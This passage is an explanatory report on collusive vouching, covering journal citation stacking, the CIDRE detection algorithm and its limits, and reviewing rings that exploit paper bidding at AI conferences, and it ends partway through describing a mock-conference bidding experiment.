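# Detecting collusive vouching in the reputation signals used by AI governance

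## How vouching works and what happens when it is traded

Collusive vouching happens when one party endorses, cites, rates or certifies another because of an agreement or an expected return, regardless of merit. It occurs in scholarly publishing, on online marketplaces and on sites that host software. It matters for AI governance because regulators and the public can seldom test an AI model or an expert for themselves. They rely on endorsements from others, which lose their value once the endorsers start trading favours.

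*Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (Wu and Konstantinidis, 2025) defines trustworthiness as the objective quality that makes someone deserve trust, and reputation as a community's collective perception of that quality, formed from ratings, reviews and referrals. Reputation is built from vouches, which are public or recorded statements by one party that another is good, competent or safe. Citations, reviewers' high scores, star ratings, letters of endorsement and audit opinions are all vouches, though a citation is weaker than a reviewer's high score. Some software projects now use the word itself. Mitchell Hashimoto's tool Vouch keeps out would-be contributors nobody has vouched for, and Willison (2026) described it as a response to a flood of worthless AI-generated code submissions.

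Reciprocal vouching means that two or more parties vouch for each other, for honest or dishonest reasons. Vouching is collusive when the reason is an agreement or an expected return. A ring is a group whose members vouch for each other under an agreement, either directly or in a circle, where Ann vouches for Ben, Ben for Carla and Carla for Ann. Records show who vouched for whom but rarely why, and only the reason distinguishes collusive vouching from other vouching. Reciprocity alone doesn't show whether vouching is collusive, because two honest specialists may praise each other's work for years, and the circle of Ann, Ben and Carla contains no pair who vouched for each other.

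### Where AI governance relies on vouching

Expert endorsements and publication records help to decide who advises governments. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, provides for a scientific panel that advises the European Commission's AI Office and can alert it to systemic risks from general-purpose models. The Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) asked applicants for a doctorate or equivalent experience, and for "proven scientific impact" on AI research or the study of AI's effects. Applicants could attach a statement from a public authority attesting to their expertise, and the Commission could ask to see publications. The call excluded anyone who worked for an AI provider or had a contract with one. The Commission appointed 60 experts in June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent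 expert support* (2026). Nothing suggests that any of them traded endorsements. But a publication record is made up of earlier vouches, from the reviewers who approved each paper and the researchers who cited it. A rule about ties to companies does not cover trades of these vouches among academics.

Outside evaluators are organisations other than the developer that test an AI model or audit the developer's safety practices. Four of them have agreed to work inside OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). One is the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, whose *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms. For six weeks, Transluce's staff will review the tests that OpenAI uses to catch deception and manipulation in its models. Transluce takes no fee. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests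 for more access and may ask Transluce to redact non-public information. Transluce keeps editorial control and will publish which of its requests OpenAI declined. Researchers interviewed by the US broadcaster NPR for *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) thought the access was too narrow. Transluce's report will count as a vouch only if its findings are favourable, and the weight of a favourable finding depends on whether Transluce could have published an unfavourable one. It could publish only some unfavourable findings, because the agreement bars it from publishing results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full text.

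Community ratings come from the general public. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a website that the French government runs for comparing AI models. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models, votes for the better one, and only then learns which models wrote them. By February 2026 the site had collected more than 250,000 votes. Since November 2025 the government has published a ranking based on these votes. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method that gives each competitor a strength and sets the chance that A beats B at A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. The paper calls the positions "indicative rather than definitive", partly because the voters select themselves. The ranking is an educational tool with no legal force, so it has the lowest stakes of the three uses.

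### What a vouch is worth

Suppose an endorser endorses good work with probability 0.8 and bad work with probability 0.3. These figures are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any others. A single endorsement favours "good" over "bad" by a likelihood ratio of 0.8 to 0.3, or about 2.7 to 1. Ratios from independent endorsers multiply, so five such endorsements favour "good" by (0.8/0.3)⁵, or about 135 to 1.

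Suppose half of all endorsements are trades, which the endorser gives regardless of the work's quality. Good work then receives an endorsement with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, up from 0.8, and bad work with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65, up from 0.3. The likelihood ratio for one endorsement falls to 1.38, and five endorsements favour "good" by only about 5 to 1. If every endorsement is a trade, both probabilities are 1, and no number of endorsements gives the reader any evidence of quality.

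| Share of endorsements that are trades | Chance that good work gets one | Chance that bad work gets one | Odds for "good" from five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0.80 | 0.30 | 135 to 1 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 0.37 | 53 to 1 |
| 25% | 0.85 | 0.475 | 18 to 1 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.65 | 5 to 1 |
| 75% | 0.95 | 0.825 | 2 to 1 |
| all | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 |

A vouch is informative only to the extent that the voucher would have withheld it from something bad. Trading one endorsement in ten already cuts the original odds by more than half. The effect on a decision depends on how common good work is. If one submission in ten is good, five honest endorsements raise the chance that a submission is good from 10% to about 94%. If half of endorsements are traded, five raise it only to 36%. A reader who doesn't know about the trading will still believe the chance is 94%.

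The table assumes that whether one endorsement is traded is independent of whether the others are. Rings break that assumption. Suppose the five endorsers are equally likely to be all honest or all members of one ring. Good work gets all five endorsements with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8⁵, about 0.66, and bad work with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3⁵, about 0.50. The ratio is 1.3 to 1, so five endorsements together are slightly weaker evidence than one endorsement in the table's half-traded case. Four endorsements and one refusal are much stronger evidence of good work, at about 14 to 1, because the refusal rules out a ring. Unanimous praise is therefore poor evidence when the endorsers might be working together, and a visible record of refusals is useful.

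Philosophers disagree about whether a novice should side with the larger number when experts disagree. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, criticised the idea. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that doing so is often a mistake, but argues that Goldman's case rests on a principle about non-independent opinions that does not hold in general. The arithmetic above gives Coady some support, because the number of experts who agree can still be informative when they talk to each other or trained together, so long as each would have refused to endorse bad work.

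Trading also weakens the deterrent effect of reputation. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) point out in *Dissociative Identity* that a reputation system punishes as well as informs: a driver with low ratings loses passengers and may lose the job, and that prospect keeps other drivers careful. Someone who can trade for a good rating hides a poor record and avoids the penalty for it.

### Four kinds of conduct behind one record

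Benign affinity is the honest tendency of people in the same field to cite, review and endorse each other, and it is common in small fields. If 50 reviewers in a narrow specialty each have one paper at a conference and each review four of the other 49 papers at random, any two of them review each other's papers with probability (4/49)². About eight of the 1,225 possible pairs will therefore do so by chance. Each such pair forms a two-cycle, in which an author of each paper reviews the other paper. An investigator who assumed that the same 50 people were assigned papers from a whole conference of 5,000 would expect only 0.0008 two-cycles among them, and would take eight as overwhelming proof of a collusion ring. Each of these expectations comes from a null model, a statistical picture of how many vouches honest behaviour would produce. An excess over that number is not evidence of collusion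 unless the null model has been shown to account for the specialty.

In friendly leniency, one party marks another up out of goodwill, or in a vague hope of goodwill later, without any agreement. *Are peer reviewers influenced by their work being cited?* found a pattern that may reflect such leniency in more than 37,000 peer reviews from four journals that publish their reviews. Reviewers whose own work the paper cited were less likely than others to recommend acceptance in the first round, but more likely to in later rounds. The study compared reviewers of the same manuscript, so the paper's quality could not explain the difference. A reviewer who asks for a missing reference and then approves the corrected paper may be doing the job well. eLife's *Coercive citations* notes that reviewers sometimes suggest their own papers because they think an author has overlooked relevant work, and that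 some have exploited the practice. The data fit reviewers who are conscientious, flattered or returning a favour, and recommendations alone cannot distinguish between them.

In an explicit exchange, the parties state terms. Xing and Brian (2026), in *Looking for Bidding Teammates*, document public posts in which reviewers for computer science conferences look for strangers to trade with. Each agrees to bid on the other's submission, meaning to declare an interest in reviewing it, and to give it a high score if assigned. Xing and Brian also explain why such a deal should collapse. Writing an inflated review can't secure one in return, because the partner decides separately about the other paper. It also takes effort and risks a penalty, so in a single round a reviewer is always better off writing an honest review, and both sides can foresee this. Enforcement can hold the bargain together,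 since authors see the reviews of their own papers, the next deadline is only months away, and the recruiting group remembers who kept their word. Unlike vouching between friends, an exchange therefore tends to need repetition and some way to check on partners.

Some endorsers are paid for their vouches, and others are fake. One person may control many fake accounts, known as sybils, and use them to praise a single product or seller. Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru note in *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems* that such accounts can carry out real transactions with each other, which produces feedback that passes a check for authenticity. Neither paid nor fake endorsers need a vouch in return, so their vouches may run in only one direction, and a search for reciprocity would then miss them.

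Telling the four explanations apart takes evidence from outside the record. If strangers rate the same work as highly as friends do, benign affinity is the likely explanation. If one party's praise stops as soon as the other's does, an exchange becomes more plausible than leniency. Messages, payments and admissions can settle cases that scores cannot. The amount of proof needed depends on the use. A regulator who is only deciding how far to trust an endorsement can discount one from a close friend without accusing anybody, because leniency and collusion both make bad work more likely to get through. Punishing someone for collusion requires proof of an agreement.

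### Why most flagged parties can be innocent

Collusion is presumably rarer than honesty, so even a good detector is unreliable about individuals. If 100 of 10,000 reviewers collude, a detector that catches 90% of colluders and wrongly flags 5% of honest reviewers will flag 90 colluders and 495 honest reviewers (false positives). About 15% of the 585 flagged reviewers are colluding.

The list is still useful because a person on it has a 15% chance of being a colluder, compared with 1% for reviewers overall. That justifies a closer look but is far too low for a sanction. Reducing false flags would help more than catching the remaining colluders. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.5% of honest reviewers instead of 5%, about 65% of the people flagged would be colluders, whereas catching all 100 colluders at the old error rate would raise the share only to 17%. Applying a second test with the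 same error rates would leave 81 colluders and about 25 honest reviewers on the list, making 77% of them colluders, provided that the two tests make their mistakes independently. Two measures of mutual reviewing don't meet this condition, because a close-knit specialty flagged by one is likely to be flagged by the other.

Colluders can also adapt. In Xing and Brian's simulated conference, no detector they tried had an F1 score above 0.322 against colluders who disguised their bids. The F1 score, a common measure of a detector's performance, runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged parties who are guilty with the share of guilty parties whom the detector flags. The invented detector scores 0.26.

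### Catching trades and preventing them

There are two kinds of response, and one is to look for trades after they have happened. An investigator collects the record, chooses a null model, and searches for a dense subgraph, a set of parties with unusually many vouches among themselves. Hoffman and colleagues observe that the strictest version of this search, finding a group in which everyone has dealt with everyone else, has no known method that is fast in every case, so investigators use shortcuts. Careful colluders avoid forming such groups by spreading their favours so that some members never deal with each other directly, or by mixing dishonest vouches with honest ones. Detection can lead to penalties and deter others, but only after the bad vouches have had their effect.

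The other family of methods removes the chance to trade vouches or the reward for doing so. Organisers can remove the chance through randomised assignment, choosing partly by lot who vouches for whom, so that no one can guarantee a particular pairing. A marketplace can require proof of a sale before it accepts a rating, and can make new accounts costly, which hurts the owners of fake identities most. Hoffman and colleagues caution that proof of a transaction does little against colluders who really do business with each other. A platform can remove the reward through simultaneous reveal, showing two parties' ratings of each other only after both have rated or the time to rate has run out. Neither can then hold back a rating until the other has given a good one.

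Prevention doesn't require accusing anyone, and it can also weaken the enforcement that keeps an exchange going. Xing and Brian argue that randomised assignment does both, lowering the odds of a match and making it harder to punish a partner who breaks the deal. A colluder whose partner isn't assigned as a reviewer cannot know whether the partner lost the draw or never placed the bid, and so cannot tell whom to punish. Random assignment also harms honest participants, because it sends some papers to reviewers who know less about the subject.

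## Journals that cite each other to raise their rankings

A citation is a weak vouch, but a journal collects thousands of them, and the total affects how much publishing there adds to an author's reputation. The usual measure is the journal impact factor, which the data company Clarivate publishes every June in its Journal Citation Reports. Eugene Garfield and Irving Sher devised it to help choose journals for a citation index, but many institutions now use it to judge researchers. Editors therefore have good reason to raise it, and one way is through citations from another journal.

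### The two-year window

Clarivate's *Journal Citation Reports Reference Guide* (2026) defines a journal's 2025 impact factor as the number of citations made in 2025 to anything the journal published in 2023 or 2024, divided by the number of articles and reviews it published in those two years. Citations to older work don't count. Citing other journals doesn't lower a journal's own impact factor, so a journal that supplies citations, called a donor, gives up very little.

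A few papers can raise a small journal's impact factor substantially but have little effect on a large journal's. Suppose a small journal published 100 articles in the window and they received 200 citations this year, for a factor of 2.0. If one review article in another journal cites 50 of them, the factor rises to 2.5. Fifty more citations would raise the factor of a journal with 2,000 articles and 4,000 citations only from 2.0 to 2.025.

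*Detecting anomalous citation groups in journal networks* (Kojaku, Livan and Masuda, 2021) reports a case that drew attention in 2011, in which two papers published elsewhere cited one journal so heavily that its impact factor rose by 25%. The Journal Citation Reports dropped the journals involved from that year's ranking, and both papers were later retracted. Clarivate calls this pattern citation stacking. Others call it a citation cartel, which implies an agreement.

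### How Clarivate decides

Clarivate measures what share of a recipient journal's total citations, and of its impact factor numerator, comes from a single donor journal. It checks whether the donor's citations to the recipient are concentrated in the two-year window used to calculate the impact factor, and whether individual items in the donor cite almost nothing but the recipient. It compares journals with others in the same subject category and exempts new journals, because all their papers are recent. The exact thresholds are secret. A journal that fails these checks loses its impact factor for a year. Clarivate notifies the publisher beforehand and considers appeals supported by data.

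Clarivate's *Journals Suppressed from 2024 JCR Data (2025 release)* (2025) gives figures for two pairs of journals. *Applied Organometallic Chemistry* supplied 17% of the citations counted in the impact factor of *Chemical Methodologies*, and 87% of its citations to that journal were to articles from the two years the impact factor covers. *Genetic Resources and Crop Evolution* supplied 31% of the citations counted for the *Asian Journal of Agriculture and Biology*, and 83% of its citations to that journal were to articles from those two years.

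Sami Sajjadifar, the publisher of *Chemical Methodologies*, protested to Retraction Watch (2025), a news site that covers research misconduct, that the citations came from real overlap between the two journals' subjects. He said that 17% of the citations from *Applied Organometallic Chemistry* went to his journal, which reverses Clarivate's ratio. The direction matters because a large journal can raise a small one's ranking with a small fraction of its references. After Clarivate suppressed Elsevier's *Resources Policy* in 2024, an Elsevier publisher told Retraction Watch (2024) that the suspect citations made up only 0.6% of those the journal gave, but conceded that they had substantially boosted two small journals.

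Clarivate's spokesperson said of that year's list, "We do not presume a motive or accuse these journals of wrongdoing." On that reading, a suppression is a judgement that a number has become misleading, whatever the reason.

### How CIDRE finds a group

Clarivate looks for citation stacking between named donor and recipient journals, using data that outsiders cannot inspect. Kojaku and colleagues wrote an algorithm, CIDRE (Citation Donors and Recipients), that searches an openly available database for groups of journals of any size.

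The method starts by building a citation network for each year from Microsoft Academic Graph, a database that covered 232 million papers in 48,821 journals. An arrow from journal A to journal B is weighted by the number of citations that year from A's papers to papers B had published in the previous two years. These are the citations that count toward B's impact factor.

For its null model, CIDRE uses a degree-corrected stochastic block model, which sorts journals into blocks according to whom they cite and who cites them. The blocks roughly match research fields. For any two journals, the expected number is:

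expected citations from A to B = (citations from A's field to B's field) × (A's share of its field's outgoing citations) × (B's share of its field's incoming citations)

Suppose journals A and B belong to a field whose members give each other 80,000 citations a year. If A makes 2% of the field's outgoing citations and B receives 0.5% of its incoming ones, the model predicts 80,000 × 0.02 × 0.005 = 8 citations from A to B. If B instead belonged to a distant field that received only 1,000 citations from A's field, the same percentages would give a prediction of 0.1. CIDRE raises any prediction below 1 to 1, so that a single stray citation cannot look suspicious. Eight citations from A to B would be unremarkable if both were in the same field, but if B were in the distant field, they would occur by chance about once in 100,000 tries, assuming, as the model does, that counts follow a Poisson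 distribution (the standard one for independent random events).

CIDRE next deletes every arrow that ordinary citing could explain. It keeps the arrow from A to B only if its number is significantly above the prediction at the 1% level, after correcting for the many pairs tested, and more than half of A's citations to B fall inside the two-year window.

CIDRE uses the surviving arrows to give each journal two scores. The donor score is the share of a journal's outgoing citations that are excessive and go to other journals in the group. The recipient score is the share of its incoming citations that are excessive and come from the group. The group starts as the whole network. CIDRE removes every journal whose scores are both below 0.15, recalculates the scores of the rest, and repeats until no more journals drop out. It has to repeat because removing a journal can push its partners' scores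 below 0.15. The remaining journals form separate clusters, and CIDRE reports those with at least 50 citations among their members.

### What the test against Clarivate's list found

CIDRE reported 184 groups for 2010 to 2019, with an average of four journals each. There is no list of proven cartels, so Kojaku and colleagues compared these groups with the journals that the Journal Citation Reports had suppressed for citation stacking. They merged pairs of suppressed journals that had a journal in common, which gave 22 groups. They counted one of the 22 as found if a CIDRE group shared at least two journals with it and at least half of the CIDRE group's journals belonged to it.

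The paper's text says CIDRE found 12 of the 22 groups, while a figure caption gives 11. The text counts groups that CIDRE matched in any year, and the caption counts only those it matched in the year of suppression or earlier. Eleven is exactly half of 22, so the abstract's "more than half" for early or same-year detection is slightly too high. CIDRE found ten of the groups earlier than the Journal Citation Reports did, and seven of those in several years before the suppression.

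Kojaku and colleagues tried three standard methods of finding communities. None matched any of the 22 groups, though each produced at least three times as many groups as CIDRE. Limiting two of the methods to groups of a few journals didn't help. These methods look for dense subgraphs, which in a journal network are mostly research fields, so searching for density alone finds journals that cite each other because they share a field.

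Many of CIDRE's misses came from gaps in the data. In three of the missed groups, the database held no citations from the donor journal to the others, because the database's software sometimes failed to parse papers, especially retracted ones. CIDRE missed the 2011 case for that reason and found it once the researchers put the two retracted papers back.

The test is not fully independent, because Kojaku and colleagues set the 0.15 threshold to fit the suppression list, on which every recipient had received at least 15% of its citations from donors. A match also shows only that CIDRE agrees with Clarivate's method, which measures something similar.

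### Why a flag is not proof of a deal

CIDRE also flagged 159 groups that the Journal Citation Reports had not suppressed. In 93 of them, a single paper or author supplied more than a fifth of the citations within the group. In another 19, a single paper or author received more than a fifth. The journals in 26 others shared at least one editor, and 21 groups fitted none of these descriptions. The suppressed groups had a similar mix, so these patterns do not distinguish groups that colluded from groups that did not.

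Some of the 159 have plain explanations. In one group of four crystallography journals, two donors gave 594 citations to one paper in *Acta Crystallographica Section C*. Without the group's citations to that paper, the journal's impact factor would have been 22% lower. The paper describes SHELXL, a program crystallographers commonly use, and both donors' submission guidelines required users of the program to cite it. In a group of 17 anthropology journals, two review articles supplied 233 citations, all but three inside the window. Four journals would have lost more than 26% of their impact factors without those citations. The *Keats-Shelley Journal*, a literature journal, raised the impact factors of seven others by publishing its annual bibliography, a 42-page document with 40 pages of references.

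Citations in other groups of journals are harder to explain by habit. Two mathematics journals had the same chief editor, and 52 of the 150 papers that one published in 2019 cited recent papers in the other. Those 52 papers had 126 authors, 107 of whom had never cited the other journal before. Something at the citing journal probably prompted them, but the record doesn't show whether it was an editor's request, a shared pool of reviewers or something else.

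A group of surgery journals resembles the crystallographers' case more closely. In 2019, two donor journals cited one paper in the *International Journal of Surgery* 483 times, accounting for 20% of the recipient's impact factor. The paper set out the SCARE guidelines for reporting surgical cases, and the donors required authors to cite it, as the crystallography journals did. But the paper's author was also managing and executive editor of both the recipient and one of the donors, and those two journals shared 79 editors. The donors had also required citations to an earlier version of the guidelines, and the new version entered the two-year window as the old one left it. Updating guidelines every two years may be good practice, but it also means there is always a version whose citations count toward the impact factor. Because authors had to make the citations in both cases, they aren't evidence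 of the recipient journal's quality. The editor's double role gives a motive that is missing from the crystallography case, but it doesn't prove collusion.

Clarivate's own judgements have met the same objection. In June 2018 it suppressed 20 journals, 14 for citing themselves and six for stacking, according to the academic publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen (2018). Three of the six covered the history of economics, and Clarivate treated one of them, *History of Economic Ideas*, as the donor and the other two as recipients. Pinzón-Fuchs, Chassonnery-Zaïgouche and Edwards trace the case to one review article that *History of Economic Ideas* had solicited.

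In a letter on the History of Economics Society (2018) website, the editors argued that the field is small and few journals outside it cite its work, so one survey of recent research could supply most of a journal's citations for the year. They said removing that article's citations would solve the problem. In a passage quoted in Retraction Watch's *Journals punished by high-profile indexing service cry foul, demand a recount* (2018), the editors stressed that several countries use impact factors to build the journal rankings that guide funding and promotion. According to the summary of Phil Davis's critique in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Archives*, the case "reveals more about Clarivate's methods than citation manipulation."

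A survey of recent work puts most of its references inside the two-year window whatever its author intends, so we can't infer intent from the numbers here. We can infer that the recipients' impact factors had stopped measuring general influence. The editors' remedy of subtracting the citations would have corrected that while letting the journals keep their impact factors. It is feasible, since Clarivate has left out citations to and from retracted papers since its 2025 release. But a journal that had arranged the citations would lose only what it had gained, so it would have no reason not to try again.

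### What later detectors add

*Can open citation data detect citation stacking?* (Mohasel Arjomandi, 2026) tests CIDRE on a different open database, OpenCitations. CIDRE found none of the 15 journal pairs that Clarivate had named for 2018 to 2023, a weakness its first test did not reveal. Some of the donor journals belonged to publishers that do not deposit their reference lists, so their citations were missing from the data. But CIDRE also missed two pairs that had good data.

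One of the two pairs was *Optik*, a large journal, and the much smaller *Ukrainian Journal of Physical Optics*. Of *Optik*'s citations to the Ukrainian journal, 99.5% fell inside the window. The Ukrainian journal's recipient score was 0.83, far above the threshold, but *Optik*'s donor score was only 0.057 because it cites so many other journals. CIDRE therefore removed *Optik*, which reduced the Ukrainian journal's score to zero and left no group. Lowering the donor threshold to 0.01 expanded the largest group from 28 journals to 3,056, and CIDRE still matched none of the pairs.

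Mohasel Arjomandi's alternative keeps CIDRE's null model but flags journals individually instead of in groups. It flags any journal that receives at least 50 excessive citations making up at least 15% of its total. Between 2015 and 2023 this flagged 10 of 28 journals that Clarivate had listed for stacking, and 3.4% of all 29,611 journals in the comparison. Size explains part of the gap, since the smallest journals can't reach 50 excessive citations. Listed journals were still five times as likely to be flagged as unlisted journals of similar size.

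When Mohasel Arjomandi replaced the method's null model with one that ignores research fields, the share of journals flagged rose from 3.4% to 11.6%, but the number of listed journals caught rose only from 10 to 14. Allowing for fields therefore removes most of the false alarms but catches four fewer listed journals. A much simpler rule, which flags a journal if one donor supplies 15% of its numerator and at least 50 citations, caught seven. With so few cases, the difference between seven and ten could be due to chance.

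Even the better version flagged about 1,000 journals to catch ten, and investigators of individual reviewers face the same base-rate problem. Some of the other 990 journals may have manipulated citations without Clarivate noticing, but nobody knows how many. In a stricter test, Mohasel Arjomandi fixed a list of flagged journals before looking at Clarivate's 2025 and 2026 lists. The method had flagged one of the six newly listed journals it could evaluate, compared with 2.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

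The individual papers in the flagged pairs offer better evidence about cause. Papers that cited the recipient journal did so a median of 1.98 times, against 1.28 in comparison pairs of similar volume. The titles of the citing and cited papers were also less alike, whereas honest citation between specialists in similar subjects would make them more alike. However, title matching is crude, and an interdisciplinary journal would show the same pattern.

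A different approach is to ask what each citation is for. Gupta, Udandarao and Bandi (2026), in *Trust-Aware Citation Cartel Ranking in Scholarly Knowledge Graphs*, worked with 500,000 computer science papers and 4.9 million citations. A language model sorted 205,897 citations into six purposes, and the researchers used these labels to train a smaller model that extended the sorting to about two million. Each purpose has a weight:

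| Purpose of the citation | Weight |
| --- | --- |
| Uses the cited method, tool or data | 1.0 |
| Compares results | 0.7 |
| Supports a claim | 0.5 |
| Criticises or contrasts | 0.3 |
| Gives background | 0.2 |
| Perfunctory or ceremonial | 0.1 |

Gupta and colleagues then scored communities of papers on six features. Four describe the network: how dense the community's citations are, how far they exceed the expected number, how often they are mutual, and whether heavily cited papers link to each other. The fifth is the share of "superficial" citations, meaning background or perfunctory ones, and the sixth is how far the papers fall in a ranking when weak citations count for less. The researchers standardised and averaged the six scores to set the order in which a human should inspect the communities.

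The top community had 1,079 papers and 8,603 citations among them, about 254 times the expected number, and 64% of the citations the model sorted were superficial (background or perfunctory). Both figures are weaker evidence of collusion than they seem. The expected number is based on how often papers cite and are cited but doesn't account for field, so any close-knit specialty would exceed it many times over. The superficial share is only six points above the rate for all sorted citations, which was about 58%. The smaller model also labelled citations from titles and abstracts, without seeing the sentences that contained them, and it agreed with the language model's labels 77.5% of the time.

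Other communities in the top five had between 6,960 and 22,125 papers, which is the size of a research field and far too large for a ring. Gupta and colleagues checked that their ranking differs from simpler ones, but not whether any known case of manipulation ranks high on it. They present it as a ranked list of communities to inspect, which is all the evidence supports. It is still worth studying why papers cite each other, because the purpose of a citation bears on merit in a way that citation counts do not. The shortage of confirmed cases limits every method of this kind. *Deep Graph Learning for Anomalous Citation Detection* (2022) identified the lack of a large set of known examples as an obstacle to machine learning.

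### What journals did after suppression

Clarivate suppresses few journals. It suppressed four in 2023, 17 in 2024, 20 in 2025 and eight in 2026, according to slides by Clarivate's Delgado (2026), in *Sesión D5*. The 2026 release covered 22,643 journals, so Clarivate suppressed about one in 2,800. Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine, reported that stacking accounted for 11 of the 17 suppressions in 2024. It accounted for only four of the 20 in 2025. These counts are weak evidence of whether manipulation is rising or falling, because Clarivate sometimes revises its methods and added about 7,200 journals to the ranking in 2024, which explains part of that year's jump.

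Kojaku and colleagues found that CIDRE flagged none of the suppressed groups more than a year after suppression, and they suggest that the journals had stopped. The result is encouraging but covers only a dozen groups. CIDRE would have stopped flagging a group the next year anyway if the flag came from one review article, and it would also have missed a group that learned to spread its citations more thinly. Some journals have been suppressed from the Journal Citation Reports repeatedly, and Moussa studied them in 2022 (cited in Mohasel Arjomandi).

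Publishers have responded in different ways. The *Jordan Journal of Mechanical and Industrial Engineering*, suppressed in 2025 for citing itself, promised stricter checks on citations. Elsevier said it might retract the flagged papers in *Resources Policy*, or at least review them again. Wiley appealed over *Applied Organometallic Chemistry* and said its own investigation had found no integrity problem.

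Clarivate objected to the number of citations that *Climate Change Economics* received from *Environmental Science and Pollution Research*. Its editor, Robert Mendelsohn, refused to change anything and answered that climate economics ought to connect with natural science. That is a fair objection to a null model that expects few citations between distant fields, but it doesn't explain why, by Mohasel Arjomandi's count, 85.5% of those citations went to papers from the previous two years.

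The surgery journals changed only under outside pressure, years after CIDRE had flagged them. By 2022 the *International Journal of Surgery* had an impact factor of 15.3, the second highest in its category. In an investigation published on 12 March 2026, Retraction Watch found that requiring authors to cite reporting guidelines had inflated that figure. Riaz Agha, the surgeon who founded and still edits the journal, had developed the guidelines. Retraction Watch (2026) reported in April that the journal's current publisher, Wolters Kluwer, had since dropped the requirement. A spokesperson said the journals had asked authors to cite all the guidelines they used, whoever wrote them. Lokman Meho, a bibliometrician who had helped with the investigation, expected the effect on impact factors to fade slowly, partly because editors can influence citations without a formal rule.

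On 19 March, a week after the investigation appeared, Clarivate put six of the group's journals on hold, according to Retraction Watch. A hold is more serious than a suppression, because Clarivate stops adding a journal's new papers to its database while it decides whether to keep the journal. Clarivate said it was concerned about the quality of the journals' content but declined to give details, so the hold is not a finding about citations.

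About 85% of the journals that Clarivate puts on hold are eventually removed from the database. *Heliyon*, a very large general journal that Clarivate put on hold in September 2024, kept its place. Its publisher audited its papers and retracted more than 650, and Clarivate lifted the hold in May 2026 (Retraction Watch, *Clarivate removes hold on mega-journal Heliyon after internal audit, 650+ retractions*). The journal acknowledged several problems, including citation manipulation.

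## Reviewing rings at AI conferences: what the data reveal

Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, where typically three or four reviewers score each paper, so a single score can tip the decision. Conference reviews are harder to study than citations between journals, which anyone can count, because conferences keep bids and reviewers' names confidential and none has released data in which the colluders are known. To test a detector, researchers therefore have to plant a ring in data they assume to be honest, or simulate the whole conference.

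### How papers reach reviewers

*Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000 papers by 75,000 authors for its 2026 conference, and that 28,000 people served on the committee that oversaw the reviewing. At that scale, conferences need software to match papers to reviewers. They recruit most of their reviewers from among the authors, which means many reviewers have their own papers under review at the same conference.

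The software works mainly from bids and affinity scores. Reviewers browse the submissions and bid on them, with options such as "eager", "willing" and "not willing". A program computes the affinity scores by comparing the text of each paper with the text of each reviewer's past work. Authors and reviewers also declare conflicts of interest, such as a shared employer, which rule out a pairing.

The software combines bids and affinity into one score for each reviewer-paper pair. An optimiser then picks the assignment with the highest total score. The assignment must give every paper the required number of reviews, keep every reviewer within a maximum load and respect conflicts of interest (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026, *A Unified Framework for Scalable and Robust Paper Assignment*).

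The effect of a bid depends on the formula. Jecmen, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding*, use one based on the 2016 conference of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning meeting:

combined score = ½ × affinity score × (2 for a positive bid, 1 otherwise)

Suppose a paper needs one more reviewer. Ann's past work matches it closely, with an affinity score of 0.8, but she hasn't bid on it. Ben has bid on it, though his work matches less well, with a score of 0.45. Ann's combined score is 0.40 and Ben's is 0.45, so the optimiser assigns the paper to Ben unless another paper needs him more.

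Conferences give bids this much weight because text matching is crude. When reviewers rated their own expertise on pairs of papers they knew well, one popular matching program ranked the paper they knew better at least as high as the other only 62% of the time. Bids can decide most assignments. Jecmen, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *A Dataset on Malicious Paper Bidding in Peer Review*, quote the organisers of AAAI 2021, who reported that 77.4% of assignments went to reviewers who had bid positively on the paper. The organisers estimated that 79.3% of those matches might not have happened without the bid. Together, the two figures imply that bids decided about 61% of all assignments.

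A ring exploits this by having its members bid on each other's papers. The bids put members in a position to vouch for one another, though bidding is not itself vouching.

### Littman's account

Most public knowledge of such rings goes back to a June 2021 article in *Communications of the ACM*, in which the computer scientist Michael Littman described one. The members told each other the titles of their submissions, although reviewers were not supposed to know who had written what. They hid their conflicts of interest and bid to review each other's papers, sometimes from duplicate accounts. They wrote very positive reviews, and some may have lobbied the senior committee members who weigh the reviews. Occasionally they sent threatening emails to honest reviewers whose names they had discovered. Some changed their names in the conference system during the discussion stage, perhaps to avoid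 a reputation for defending weak papers.

Littman wrote about collusion rings after three conferences held in 2019 had found evidence of them, according to Times Higher Education's *Researchers ‘plot promotions using conference collusion rings’*. Other researchers then told him about similar conduct elsewhere in computer science, and there were allegations about the panels that review grants for US funding agencies. Littman also suggested that senior researchers had trapped some junior ones into taking part, so some members may not have joined for the favours.

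Littman's evidence is second-hand. He relied on an investigation by the conference's programme chairs, the academics who run its reviewing, and he withheld the conference's name. Outsiders can't check how the chairs distinguished a ring from a group of friends. But duplicate accounts, threats and changed names are much harder to explain innocently than mutual praise, and a table of bids doesn't contain such evidence. Littman warned that colluders might never face consequences unless conferences had better ways of investigating them.

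### What people do when told to cheat

Jecmen, Yoon and their colleagues collected the first public data on malicious bidding by asking students in a graduate artificial intelligence course at Carnegie Mellon University to cheat at a mock conference. Each student received a reviewer's profile, a paper of their own and, in most cases, one to three partners. The 28 papers consisted only of titles. In the first round 35 students bid honestly, and in the second 31 bid with the aim of reviewing their partners' papers. The researchers warned them that the organisers might look for suspicious bidding, such as making only one positive bid.

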